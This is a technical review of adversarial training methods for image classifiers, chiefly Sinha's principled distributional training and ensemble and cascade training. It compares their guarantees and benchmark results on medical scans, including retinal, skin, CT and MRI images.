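Each update works as in standard adversarial training, except that a penalty replaces the limit on how much each pixel can change. Starting from each unaltered scan, the software takes several steps to increase the loss minus γ times the squared distance from that scan. Sinha and colleagues used 15 steps.

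At each step, the penalty pulls a pixel back towards its original value, more strongly the further the pixel has moved. The pixel settles where this pull balances the gradient of the loss, so the algorithm does not have to shrink changes to fit a perturbation budget.

The single peak also makes it valid to hold the altered image fixed during the parameter update, because the worst image in Sinha's setting is unique and moves smoothly with the parameters. Danskin's theorem does not quite justify this step in standard adversarial training.

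Sinha and colleagues prove that their training method approaches a stationary point, where the gradient of the objective is zero, at the same rate as ordinary training. Stopping the inner search slightly early adds only a limited error. As with ordinary training of deep networks, the stationary point may not be the best possible network. Their implementation took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, as did other adversarial methods.

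### The certificate

The bound derived above concerns a known collection of scans, whereas a hospital wants a guarantee for patients it has not yet seen. Sinha and colleagues extend it to the population from which the n training scans came. With probability at least 1 − e^(−t),

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P\big[L(\theta,z)\big]\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\epsilon_n(t)$$

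P₀ is now the true population, and ε_n(t) allows for the chance that the training scans are unrepresentative. It is unrelated to the perturbation budget ε. The inequality holds simultaneously for all ρ and γ. It is tightest when ρ equals the average transport cost of the attacker's changes to the training scans under penalty γ. This average is 0.51 in the two-scan example.

The term ε_n(t) makes the full guarantee useless for a typical hospital network. It grows roughly with √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of training scans. A two-class ResNet-50 has about 24 million parameters, so with 5,000 scans √(d/n) is about 69. A network that gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 5% has a loss of about 3, so a limit near 69 is too high to be useful. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too large for security-critical use.

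They offer a second certificate without this term, which covers only a particular set of m test scans:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ \sup_{c(z,z_i)\le\rho}L(\theta,z)\ \le\ \gamma\rho+\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)$$

The left side is the average loss when an attacker changes every scan in the worst way possible at a transport cost of at most ρ per scan. The certificate therefore also bounds the average loss under an attacker with a fixed limit per scan, though not the loss on each scan. A hospital could compute the right side for several penalties and use the lowest result. The penalties must be high enough that the maximization defining φ has a single peak, because otherwise the software may underestimate φ and the computed bound may be too low.

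The result also bounds the error rate. A classifier that misdiagnoses a scan gives the correct diagnosis a probability of at most 0.5, so its cross-entropy loss on that scan is at least 0.69. If the certified average loss is 0.1, attacks within the limit can make the classifier wrong on at most 0.1/0.69, or about 14%, of the test scans, though the certificate does not identify which ones.

### An average does not protect a given patient

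The limit ρ applies to the total squared pixel change per scan, averaged over the whole collection, so an attacker can concentrate most of the change on a few scans. To cover every attack that changes each pixel of a 224 × 224 greyscale scan by up to 4/255, a hospital would need a ρ of 50,176 × (4/255)², or about 12.3. A distributional attacker with that ρ could leave 999 scans out of 1,000 untouched and make a total squared change of about 12,300 to the last, enough to turn almost a quarter of its pixels from black to white. The certificate would still hold, because one misdiagnosed scan adds little to the average loss.

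The distributional attacker's allowance suits some threats better than others. Finlayson and colleagues described an insurer that adds noise only to mildly positive retinal images, where a small change can reverse the classifier's answer. The distributional attacker likewise concentrates on the scans where changes do the most damage. A limit on average loss could therefore be useful to a regulator concerned with total fraud across many claims, but not to a patient who wants to know whether a particular result is safe.

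Some other methods certify individual images. *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presents a method that computes an upper bound on the error any attack can cause for a given network and test input, and trains the network to lower that bound. On MNIST, the method certified that no attack changing each pixel by up to about 26/255 could cause more than 35% test error. This figure also describes a whole test set, but it comes from checking each image separately, so it is known which images no allowed attack can cause the network to misclassify.

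Randomised smoothing also gives a guarantee for each image. The software adds random noise to many copies of the scan, classifies them all and returns the most common diagnosis. The larger the majority, the further an attacker must move the original scan to overturn it. With two diagnoses and Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the result cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

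where p is the probability that a noisy copy receives the majority diagnosis and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. The guarantee is probabilistic because software must estimate p from a finite number of copies. *Wasserstein Smoothing* (2019) describes the approach as an effective way to build certifiably robust classifiers.

For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. Spread evenly over the 50,176 pixels of the scan above, this is a change of about 0.7/255 per pixel, less than one brightness level. Covering every attack at 4/255 would require a radius of about 3.5. Smoothing can therefore protect a particular patient's scan, but it may cover only very small changes when the image is large.

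*Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) combines the two kinds of guarantee by deriving a distributional certificate for classifiers smoothed with noise. Averaging over Gaussian noise also removes the kinks that ReLUs leave in the loss, so smoothing is one way to avoid replacing the ReLUs.

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (2019) uses Wasserstein distance to compare individual images rather than collections of scans. The distance depends on how much brightness must move between pixels to turn one image into the other, and how far it must move. Shifting the edge of a rib by one pixel is therefore a small change, even though some pixel values change a lot. *Wasserstein Smoothing* certifies classifiers against attacks on individual images measured by this distance.

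### The original experiments

Sinha and colleagues first trained small networks on synthetic points in a plane, with one class in a central disc and the other in a ring around it. About 70% of the points lay in the disc. An attacker would mostly push those points outwards, so a robust boundary should leave extra room around them. With γ = 2, their method moved the boundary further out than ordinary training or a Euclidean version of FGSM training. The boundary was evenly round with ELUs but remained lopsided with ReLUs, for which the guarantee does not hold.

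They then trained a convolutional network with ELUs on MNIST, setting γ to about 0.37. The loss minus the penalty had a single peak, as the conditions require, for 98% of the training images. They compared their method with ordinary training and with training on one-step, iterative and PGD attacks of matching average size. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered digits. Sinha's network made the fewest errors against PGD attacks, whether limited by Euclidean distance or by the largest pixel change. The paper presents these error rates only as graphs.

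The team attributes the gain to smaller gradients around each image. Small gradients can also be a sign of gradient masking, but the altered images are some evidence against that here. When the team increased the changes until the network misread a digit, the altered digit usually looked to a person like the one the network named, so the gradients still pointed towards real differences between classes.

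The certificate for MNIST stayed above the estimated worst-case test loss at every distance plotted. For the artificial data, it was almost equal to the worst-case loss near the distance used in training. Both comparisons left out ε_n(t), so they show that the computable part of the certificate is informative, but not that the full population guarantee is useful.

A third experiment tested a change of conditions instead of an attack. After a program learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, the team changed the pole's mass or length by a factor of two, or gravity by a factor of five. The table gives the average number of steps before the pole fell or the cart strayed too far, over 1,000 trials of up to 400 steps each.

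| Conditions | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavy pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Short pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both programs reached 400 steps in the three easier settings: a lighter pole, a longer pole and weaker gravity. The robust program also learned faster under the original conditions. This is the clearest numerical result in the paper, but the cart-pole task is far simpler than reading an X-ray because it describes the pole with only two numbers, each divided into coarse intervals.

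### The guarantee covers only small changes

Sinha and colleagues note that protecting against larger changes requires a lower penalty γ, and that below a certain value the penalized loss no longer has a single peak. When they halved γ on MNIST, more than 10% of the training images failed the single-peak condition. The method then became a heuristic, like standard adversarial training, and the differences between methods narrowed.

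They also compared the method with networks trained against attacks that limit the largest pixel change. The results were similar with a small training budget, but with a large one, Sinha's network did better on unaltered digits and against imperceptible attacks. It did worse against large attacks, particularly those that limited the largest pixel change. Much of that gap comes from the cost function, because training with squared distance does not prepare a network for thousands of simultaneous small changes.

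Switching to a cost based on the largest pixel change does not solve the problem. Under that cost, changing other pixels by no more than the largest change adds nothing, so the cost no longer ensures a single peak. The team could train this way only with a heuristic search, without the computational guarantee. Most studies of medical images set limits on the largest pixel change, written as k/255. A hospital can still cover these limits by converting them to squared distance, as in the calculation above, but the resulting allowance may be too large for the guarantee.

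### Later theory

*Wasserstein Distributional Robustness* research has since clarified how the method relates to standard adversarial training.

*Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* (2023) uses distances of order p, which average the p-th power of each scan's movement and then take the p-th root. Sinha's squared cost corresponds to p = 2. As p grows, the largest movement dominates the average, and at p = ∞ no scan may move further than the limit, which gives standard adversarial training. For any finite p, the distributional attacker is strictly stronger than a per-image attacker with the same limit, as the averages of 2.03 and 1.60 in the two-scan example show.

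*Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2021) gives explicit formulas for how the worst-case value and the best parameters change when the allowed distance is small. With a squared cost, the average loss rises by about √ρ times the root-mean-square slope. For the two scans, this gives √(0.51 × 8.125) ≈ 2.03, which matches the exact result because their losses are linear. The formula suggests a quick check of a trained classifier for scans with very steep gradients, since a few of them can account for most of its vulnerability.

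*Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) takes networks already robust to per-image attacks and fine-tunes them against distributional attacks. This would be easier for a hospital than training a robust network from scratch, although fine-tuning alone does not provide Sinha's certificate.

### Attackers, new hospitals and new scanners

Medical researchers have used distributional robustness for purposes other than defence against attackers. A classifier may fail at a new hospital, even without an attack, because the patients, scanners or procedures differ from those in the training data. Unlike an attacker's changes, these differences are not chosen to do the most damage. Protection against the worst nearby distribution covers both cases, provided that the new hospital's distribution is close to the training distribution.

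Images from a new scanner can easily fall outside the allowed distance from the training images. If the scanner makes every pixel ten brightness levels lighter, the squared distance on a 224 × 224 scan is 50,176 × (10/255)², or about 77. That is more than six times the allowance needed to cover every 4/255 attack, although a radiologist would have no trouble reading the lighter scan. A developer could choose a distance measure that gives uniform changes less weight, which would bring the new scanner's images closer without letting an attacker change each pixel independently by as much.

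The guarantee does not cover differences in disease prevalence. Suppose pneumothorax appears in 5% of the training scans and 10% of the scans at the new hospital. Transforming the training distribution into the hospital's requires changing some labels, and Sinha's transport cost for that is infinite. The two distributions are therefore infinitely far apart, even if the scanners are identical.

*A robust adversarial learning framework for EEG emotion recognition* applies Sinha's penalised objective to electrical recordings from the scalp. It aims to improve performance on the unknown true distribution, which it assumes lies within a suitable radius of the training data. *A Robust Learning Approach for Regression Models Based on Distributionally Robust Optimization* aims to find patients who received abnormally high radiation doses during CT exams. It fits a regression that predicts the dose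 from characteristics of the patient and the exam, and uses a Wasserstein ball to stop outliers from distorting the fit. The size of the ball acts as a penalty on the regression's weights, much as the attack budget did in the linear classifier earlier.

Both applications use worst-case training, but neither classifies medical images or faces an attacker. *Enhancing mental health diagnostics through deep learning-based image classification* classifies images and includes a Wasserstein term intended to represent realistic clinical variation. But the term aligns data from different settings and does not train the classifier against the worst nearby distribution, so the paper's results are not evidence for principled adversarial training.

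A direct test would train a smooth network on scans from one hospital, measure its accuracy under attack, and separately measure its accuracy on unaltered scans from another hospital. High accuracy on the second hospital's scans would not show that the network resists attacks, because a network can tolerate a new scanner's brightness and still misclassify scans altered with noise computed from its own gradients.

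## How the three variants compare

Outside the narrow range where its guarantee holds, the evidence that principled adversarial training works comes from experiments, as it does for standard, ensemble and cascade training. Few experiments have tested these methods against the same attack, and those few used handwritten digits or everyday photographs.

### The four methods side by side

| | Standard | Ensemble | Cascade | Principled |
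|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the altered images | The network being trained | Fixed undefended networks and the network being trained | A fixed defended network and the network being trained | The network being trained |
| Attack steps in training | Usually 7 to 10 | 1 | Up to 20 on the fixed network, 1 on the network being trained | 15 in the original experiments |
| Intended attacker | White-box, with a limit on each pixel | Transfer, without the parameters | White-box or transfer, with many steps | Anyone whose average squared change is small |
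| Guarantee | None | A bound that nobody can compute for a future attacker | None | A computable limit on the average loss, for smooth networks and small changes |
| Extra networks | None | Two or three in the ImageNet tests | One | None |
| Training cost | 8 to 11 times the gradient computations of ordinary training | About 1.5 times ordinary training per pass, with more passes | About two-thirds of ten-step standard training | 5 to 10 times ordinary training |

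A hospital that fears its classifier could be stolen has to choose between standard and principled training, because ensemble training fails against multi-step white-box attacks and cascade training does little better in the tests below. Ensemble training takes little compute and suits a classifier whose parameters stay secret.

Cascade training saves less computation than its design suggests. Na's settings amount to about 120 passes through the CIFAR-10 training images. Each pass takes three gradient computations per image, one for the one-step attack and two for the update, which uses both the original and its altered copy. Training two networks this way takes about 720 gradient computations per image, and the multi-step images for the second network add 170, for a total of about 890. Over the same 120 passes, standard adversarial training would take 1,320 with a ten-step attack and 960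 with a seven-step attack.

### Single-step, ensemble and cascade training on CIFAR-10

Na and colleagues ran the most direct comparison. Besides the single-step and cascade networks described earlier, they trained 110-layer networks with ensemble adversarial training, using two fixed undefended networks of 20 and 110 layers as sources of adversarial images. They also trained each type with the embedding term, which pulls together the scores of an image and its altered copy.

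The table gives accuracy, except in the Carlini–Wagner column, which gives the number of images out of 100 still classified correctly after the attack. The transfer columns give two figures because the team trained two sets of networks from different starting weights. The first figure is the first set's accuracy on adversarial images generated by a multi-step attack on the second set, and the second figure is the reverse.

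| Training | Unaltered | Multi-step, 4/255 | Carlini–Wagner, 4/255 | Transfer from an undefended network, 16/255 | Worst of seven transfer sources, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 92.3% | 9.2% | 4 | 70.5%, 80.5% | 27.9%, 41.0% |
| Ensemble | 92.3% | 21.1% | 6 | 77.9%, 82.7% | 54.7%, 39.5% |
| Cascade | 92.3% | 33.4% | 5 | 56.4%, 62.1% | 56.4%, 39.0% |
| Single-step with embedding term | 92.3% | 20.9% | 7 | 75.9%, 80.3% | 39.6%, 44.3% |
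| Ensemble with embedding term | 91.3% | 38.3% | 16 | 78.2%, 81.5% | 67.7%, 45.5% |
| Cascade with embedding term | 91.5% | 42.5% | 15 | 71.9%, 72.2% | 63.9%, 40.9% |

Cascade training beat ensemble training by 12 points against the white-box multi-step attack, or by 4 points when both used the embedding term. Most of this lead probably comes from the cascade networks having trained on images from that same attack. The two methods were level under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which neither used in training. At a budget of 2/255, ensemble training with the embedding term did better, with 38 surviving images to 27, though a gap of that size could be chance in a sample of 100.

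The worst-case transfer results are less reliable than the paper suggests. In the first set, ensemble and cascade training both roughly doubled the accuracy of single-step training, but in the second set, single-step training scored 41.0%, slightly above both. The single-step figure differed by 13 points between the two sets, although the training method was the same. Na's team concluded that the ensemble and cascade networks with the embedding term also had better worst-case accuracy in the second set. The ensemble network did, at 45.5%, but the cascade network scored 40.9%, no better than plain single-step training.

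In both sets, ensemble training did beat single-step training against adversarial images generated from an undefended network, and the plain cascade came last by 14 and 18 points. An outsider attacking a hospital's classifier would probably generate images this way, and ensemble training was designed to stop this kind of attacker.

Adversarial images computed on ensemble-trained networks were often the most damaging to other defended networks. Na's team suggests that ensemble-trained networks are trained on more varied perturbations, which makes attacks computed on them more general. If so, a vendor that publishes an ensemble-trained classifier also gives attackers a good model for computing attacks on other defended classifiers.

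### Cascade training against standard training

Na's comparison did not include standard adversarial training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner provided that comparison in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, without proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, a type of gradient masking that follows from the design of the defence. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. The other two were standard and cascade adversarial training, and the team could not reduce either one below its claimed accuracy.

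At a perturbation of 0.015 on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, or 3.8/255, cascade training had a reported accuracy of 16%, while standard adversarial training had over 70%. The 16% closely matches Na's own Carlini–Wagner counts of 15 and 16 and does not come from a new attack. The study's summary table gives 15%. With 100 images, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, and the two methods used different network designs, but neither problem could account for a gap of more than 50 points.

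Athalye's team left out ensemble adversarial training because Tramèr's paper claimed only black-box security. It left out principled adversarial training and the certified defence by Raghunathan and colleagues because those papers offered proofs. The study is therefore not evidence against either variant. Na's white-box result for ensemble training was 6 of 100 images, or 16 with the embedding term, which is no better than the cascade.

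### The baselines for principled training

In *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, the image comparisons used only MNIST digits and included no ensemble or cascade network. The iterative and PGD baselines used 15 steps, as did the principled method.

MNIST is a weak test of any defence. Tramèr and colleagues point out that rounding each pixel to black or white makes a digit classifier about as robust as adversarial training does. Rounding would not work for chest X-rays, because the diagnosis depends on the shades of grey. Principled training's lead on digits therefore gives little reason to expect the same lead on scans.

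### Later attacks on ensemble-trained networks

The main claimed benefit of ensemble training is protection against transfer attacks, which have become stronger. *Image classification adversarial attack with improved resizing transformation and ensemble models* tested the three kinds of ensemble-trained ImageNet network that Tramèr's team introduced, using altered images that were each computed on four undefended networks at once. An iterative attack with momentum, which carries part of each gradient over to the next step, fooled the three networks on 45.2%, 41.6% and 25.4% of images. The paper's own attack, which adds a resizing step, raised these rates to 82.7%, 77.0% and 64.1%.

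The defence failed even though the four source networks included designs that had also supplied images for the ensemble training. The main condition of Tramèr's theorem is that future attackers are not much stronger than those in training. Better transfer methods broke this condition without access to the target's parameters.

### Whether more varied attacks give more robustness

The argument for both ensemble and cascade training is that training images should be varied. A network trained on one attack learns to resist only that attack, and images from other networks reveal weaknesses that the attack misses. Training on varied images removes these weaknesses and also protects against attacks not used in training.

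Networks that train on a weak attack tend to resist only that attack. Athalye's team examined thermometer encoding, a defence that replaces each pixel with a string of zeros and ones. Its developers combined it with adversarial training on a seven-step attack adapted to the encoding, and reported 80% accuracy under that attack at 8/255. A stronger attack cut this to 30%. *CARE* (2024), a paper on defences for security software, says that training against one type of attack can even make a model more vulnerable to others.

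But training on a strong attack also protects against other attacks. Mądry's PGD-trained network kept 47% accuracy under Athalye's attacks at 8/255, close to its 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD. However, Athalye's team notes that networks trained with per-pixel limits have only limited resistance to changes measured in other ways.

Whether adversarial images from other networks expose new weaknesses in a network also depends on the attack used to train it. Tramèr's single-step network made more errors on images from undefended networks than on its own one-step images. Mądry's PGD-trained network, by contrast, resisted images computed on another network far better than images computed on itself, so it would have little to gain from training on images from other networks.

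There is only modest evidence that variety itself improves robustness. In Tramèr's tests, a third fixed source barely helped against transfer attacks and made the network weaker against a white-box attack. The later momentum attacks had success rates 0.4 to 6.2 points lower against the Inception v3 network with three fixed sources than against the one with two. On MNIST, randomly blanking input pixels during single-step training reduced gradient masking in some networks, presumably because it diversified the altered images. Tramèr's team did not try this on ImageNet because earlier work had found that it hurts accuracy there.

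*Adversarial Attack and Defence through Adversarial Training and Feature Fusion* trained separate versions of a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, each on original images mixed with one kind of altered image. The alterations came from FGSM, speckle noise and DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the diagnosis. Another version, trained on all three kinds, was more robust than the FGSM version. The paper attributes this to the larger amount of training data, so the experiment cannot show what the variety of altered images contributed.

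The evidence on protection against unseen attacks, the most important part of the argument, is mixed. Tramèr's team counted how many perpendicular changes could fool a network on each of 500 images, stopping at 100. At budgets of about 10/255 or more, the count for the single-step network was zero on about 80% of images, but at least 90 on most of the others. With ensemble training, only a small share of images had such high counts. The search follows the gradient, so a count of zero may be due to masking rather than safety. Xiao's tests with image generators, described earlier, also favour ensemble training.

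Other evidence is against the claim. Variety hardly helped Na's networks under the Carlini–Wagner attack unless they also used the embedding term, and later transfer attacks succeeded against ensemble-trained networks. Vijaykeerthy's chain of models was barely more resistant to PGD than a model trained on PGD alone. Using more varied attacks helps when the attack used to train a network is weak, but it is a poor substitute for training on a strong one.

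### Which variants researchers still use

Standard adversarial training is still the reference method. Zhao and colleagues describe PGD training as one of the most successful approaches and present later methods as extensions of it. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 aims to reduce the computation adversarial training requires by generating adversarial images in a single step on the network being trained, while preventing catastrophic overfitting.

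Free adversarial training and Wong's single-step method now serve much of the purpose of ensemble and cascade training. In 2017, multi-step training on ImageNet took a great deal of computation, and using adversarial images generated on fixed networks was a way to avoid it. The two newer methods have sharply reduced the computation needed, and both give some protection against white-box attacks, which was never claimed for ensemble training.

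Researchers now use ensemble training mainly as a point of comparison, a target for new transfer attacks and a source of ideas. *HQMSGAN*, a recent proposal for a partly quantum defence, says that ensemble training produces more diverse changes but converges slowly and performs poorly in some settings. *CARE* lists several successors, including one that adds domain adaptation, and itself extends the idea to attacks that use no gradients. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) cites a version for federated learning, in which institutions train a shared model without pooling their data. Hospitals might find this version useful, since they often cannot share scans.

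Principled training continues mostly as theory, and even the 2025 method for fine-tuning robust networks lacks the original certificate. The original method has seen limited use because it requires smooth networks and small perturbations. Randomised smoothing also offers a guarantee for each image, which a patient would value more. Cascade training appears to have no active users. Its white-box accuracy was far below that of standard training, and faster single-step methods removed its speed advantage.

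### The missing medical comparison

A search found no medical study that tests two or more of the ensemble, cascade and principled methods on the same images, or that compares any of them with standard adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* similarly reports that there is no direct, standardised comparison of the robustness of different network designs in medicine.

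The closest work varies other parts of the training. Dong and colleagues compared standard adversarial training, TRADES, MART and two further methods on retinal and skin photographs. One of the two, Multi-Perturbations Adversarial Training (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), trains on several kinds of perturbation instead of one. At every budget from 1/255 to 8/255, it was more accurate under PGD than standard adversarial training, by 0.1 to 4.3 points. This is the best medical evidence for training on varied perturbations, but the gains are small and the test attack was PGD, which standard adversarial training already uses. *Adversarial attacks and adversarial robustness in computational pathology* compared PGD training with a version that handles real and adversarial images in separate normalisation layers, which did not do better.

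Several medical papers mention ensembles but do not use ensemble adversarial training. *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) used an ensemble of networks to attack chest X-ray classifiers, but its adversarial training was a form of the standard method, with ten-step PGD at 4/255. *Leveraging Statistical Invariants to Fortify CNN Based Medical Diagnostics* defends an X-ray classifier by combining several models at diagnosis, much as Paul's team did for lung nodules. Neither result is evidence about training on images from fixed outside networks.

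A medical comparison would be feasible. A team could fine-tune one network design on a public set of scans with standard, ensemble and cascade training, and train a smooth version with the principled method. It should repeat each run several times, since Na's worst-case transfer figure for single-step training changed by 13 points between two sets of networks. The team should then test every network against the same many-step white-box attack and against newer transfer attacks computed on pre-trained networks that were not used in training.

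## How much robustness adversarial training gives on medical images

Most robustness measurements on medical images cover standard adversarial training and close relatives such as TRADES and MART. An undefended diagnostic classifier loses almost all of its accuracy under a strong attack, and adversarial training restores part of it. The measured gain depends on the test. In several published results, giving every patient the same diagnosis would have been at least as accurate as the defended classifier.

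### The largest benchmark

Dong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks, which are smaller than the ResNet-50s that Finlayson's team attacked, on two public collections. Messidor has 1,200 retinal photographs graded for diabetic retinopathy on a four-step scale, and the team trained on 960 of them, leaving 240 for testing. ISIC 2017 has 2,750 skin photographs in three classes. The team set a two-class and a multi-class task on each collection and trained for 100 epochs on PGD examples with a maximum budget of 8/255. The five main test attacks were FGSM, PGD with 20 steps of 1/255, Carlini–Wagner, Square Attack and AutoAttack, each at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255.

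On the two-class retinal task, the undefended network classified 71.3% of the 240 unaltered images correctly. PGD cut its accuracy to 21.3% at 1/255 and to 0.0% at 8/255. The network with standard adversarial training had an accuracy of 58.8% on unaltered images and 43.3% under PGD at 8/255.

AutoAttack is a harder test than PGD alone because it combines four attacks, and an image counts as correctly classified only if the classifier labels it correctly under all of them. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four. Two are versions of PGD that need no hand-tuned step size. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square regions of the image and keeps each change that raises the loss. It uses no gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it. *Salient Information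 Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) gives this as a reason to trust AutoAttack results.

The table shows two-class accuracy under AutoAttack. MPAdvT, the multi-perturbation method, draws a new budget (about 2.6/255 to 10/255) and number of steps for each batch and leaves about half of the batches unaltered. HAT, or helper-based adversarial training, is designed to limit the loss of clean accuracy.

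| Training | Retinal, unaltered | Retinal, 4/255 | Retinal, 8/255 | Skin, unaltered | Skin, 4/255 | Skin, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 71.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 64.9% | 8.4% | 1.6% |
| Standard adversarial | 58.8% | 52.3% | 42.1% | 61.2% | 48.4% | 34.8% |
| TRADES | 62.1% | 46.3% | 25.4% | 62.3% | 41.5% | 18.9% |
| MART | 55.0% | 52.5% | 49.2% | 61.1% | 49.7% | 32.3% |
| MPAdvT | 59.5% | 52.5% | 42.7% | 61.2% | 48.9% | 35.7% |
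| HAT | 62.5% | 46.3% | 20.0% | 68.6% | 44.1% | 22.3% |

TRADES and HAT kept more accuracy on unaltered images but lost more under attack. MPAdvT and standard training are indistinguishable on the retinal images. They differ by 0.6 points at 8/255, and with 240 test images the standard error of each figure is about 3 points.

Dong's team also attacked the networks without access to their parameters, using PGD images computed on a MobileNetV2 network. On the two-class retinal task, these transfer attacks at 8/255 cut the undefended network's accuracy to 10.4%. The network with standard adversarial training kept 55.8%, 3 points below its clean accuracy. Adversarial training therefore protects much better against attackers who lack the model's parameters than against those who have them.

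### What a constant answer would score

If a classifier gives every patient the same diagnosis, no attack can change its output. Its robust accuracy at any perturbation budget is the share of test patients who have that diagnosis. With two classes, always predicting the more common one therefore gives a robust accuracy of at least 50%.

At a perturbation size of 8/255, every defended network in the table scores below 50% on both kinds of image. On skin photographs, all five already score below 50% at 4/255. At 2/255, they score between 52.7% and 57.6% under AutoAttack, only 3 to 8 points above the 50% minimum.

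Always giving the most common answer on Messidor's two-class task probably scores above 50%. In the published grades, 546 of the 1,200 images are grade 0 (no retinopathy), and 153, 247 and 254 are grades 1, 2 and 3. If the task separates healthy eyes from diseased ones, a constant answer scores about 54.5%. If it separates grades 0 and 1 from grades 2 and 3, a constant answer scores about 58%. On the four-grade task, always answering "no retinopathy" scores about 45.5%. The undefended ResNet-18 scored 50.0% on that task before any attack, and the five defended versions scored 42.5% to 47.3%, so these networks had learned little that an attack could undo.

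MART's results look the most like those of a classifier that gives every image the same label. On the two-class retinal task, AutoAttack at 8/255 changed the number of correct answers by only 14 out of 240, and under the transfer attack accuracy rose slightly, from 55.0% to 55.8%. A network that calls nearly every eye diseased would produce similar figures, though Dong and colleagues count MART among the more robust methods. Sensitivity and specificity, the shares of diseased and healthy patients that a classifier labels correctly, would show whether MART does this, because a constant classifier scores 100% on one and 0% on the other.

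The same doubt applies to the study that introduced MPAdvT, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Diagnostic Models by Adversarial Attack* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). Four-step PGD at 4/255 cut its melanoma classifier's accuracy from 87.5% to 0.0%. Standard adversarial training brought accuracy under attack back to 80.2%, MPAdvT to 82.4%, and a misclassification-aware method modelled on MART to 82.8%. But calling every lesion benign would also score 80.2% if the test set came from the 2016 ISIC challenge, where 304 of 379 lesions were benign. The study's clean accuracies for five other melanoma networks fit that set, since they all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 379.

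The team's second measure, flip probability, gave a similar result. It is how often a diagnosis changes between neighbouring frames of a sequence in which an ordinary distortion, such as tilt or blur, gradually increases. MPAdvT lowered it from 9.52% to 0.0% for the melanoma classifier and from 12.36% to 0.0% for a retinal one. Xu's team treats this as a gain in robustness, and it may be one, but a classifier that always gave the same diagnosis would also have a flip probability of 0.0%. The retinal classifier's accuracy was 89.0% on unaltered images, but under attack it was only 25.0% with standard adversarial training, 31.1% with MPAdvT and 34.0% with the misclassification-aware method.

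### Network size and the ranking of methods

Dong and colleagues repeated the multi-class tests with MobileNetV2 and with Wide-ResNet-28-10, a much larger network. The table gives accuracy on the four retinal grades under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training | MobileNetV2 | ResNet-18 | Wide-ResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 24.2% | 28.3% | 41.5% |
| TRADES | 25.0% | 12.5% | 42.8% |
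| MART | 26.8% | 36.7% | 40.3% |
| MPAdvT | 27.0% | 29.8% | 43.7% |
| HAT | 27.5% | 1.7% | 43.9% |

The large network was more robust with every method, which agrees with Mądry's finding that robustness requires network capacity. It was also more accurate on unaltered images, scoring 56.6% to 61.2% after adversarial training, clearly above the 45.5% achieved by always giving the same answer. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy still fell just below 45.5%.

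The ranking of methods depends on the network. HAT was by far the worst method on ResNet-18 but the best, by a small margin, on MobileNetV2 and Wide-ResNet. Network size cannot explain the poor ResNet-18 result, because MobileNetV2 is smaller still. The cause is more likely how the ResNet-18 run was set up or when it stopped. On Wide-ResNet, the methods differ by fewer than ten test images, so the benchmark gives a hospital no good reason to prefer one method. It better supports choosing a network with enough capacity.

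### Cancer scans, chest X-rays and tissue slides

Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) balanced cancer and non-cancer cases in *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, so a model that always gives the same answer scores only about 50%. They fine-tuned VGG16, an older standard network, on 2,600 lung nodules from CT scans, 1,696 lesions from mammograms and 4,000 brain lesions from MRI. For adversarial training, half of each batch were PGD examples. The table gives accuracy, with PGD at ε = 0.002.

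| Scans | Unaltered, ordinary training | PGD, ordinary training | PGD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 75.4% | 26.9% | 67.7% |
| Mammography | 76.4% | 27.7% | 63.4% |
| MRI | 86.1% | 24.3% | 87.2% |

All three defended classifiers were more accurate than one that always gives the same answer, the MRI classifier by a wide margin. The preprint reports gains of 42.9 percentage points for CT and 73.2 for MRI, but its own accuracies give 40.8 and 62.9. It also concludes that no defended model regained its baseline accuracy, although the MRI model's accuracy is slightly above its baseline. The journal version, *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Robustness of Deep Learning Models*, appeared in *JCO Clinical Cancer Informatics* in March 2022.

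The budget of ε = 0.002 was tiny. Joel's team rescaled the pixels to unit variance, and values between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so if the attack acted on the rescaled pixels, the budget was at most 0.001 on the usual scale. That is about a quarter of one brightness level, and saving the image as an ordinary 8-bit file would round such a change away. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites accuracies at ε = 0.004 that match Joel's, so that budget may also be smaller than one brightness level (1/255). Joel's team found that the defence became less effective as the budget grew.

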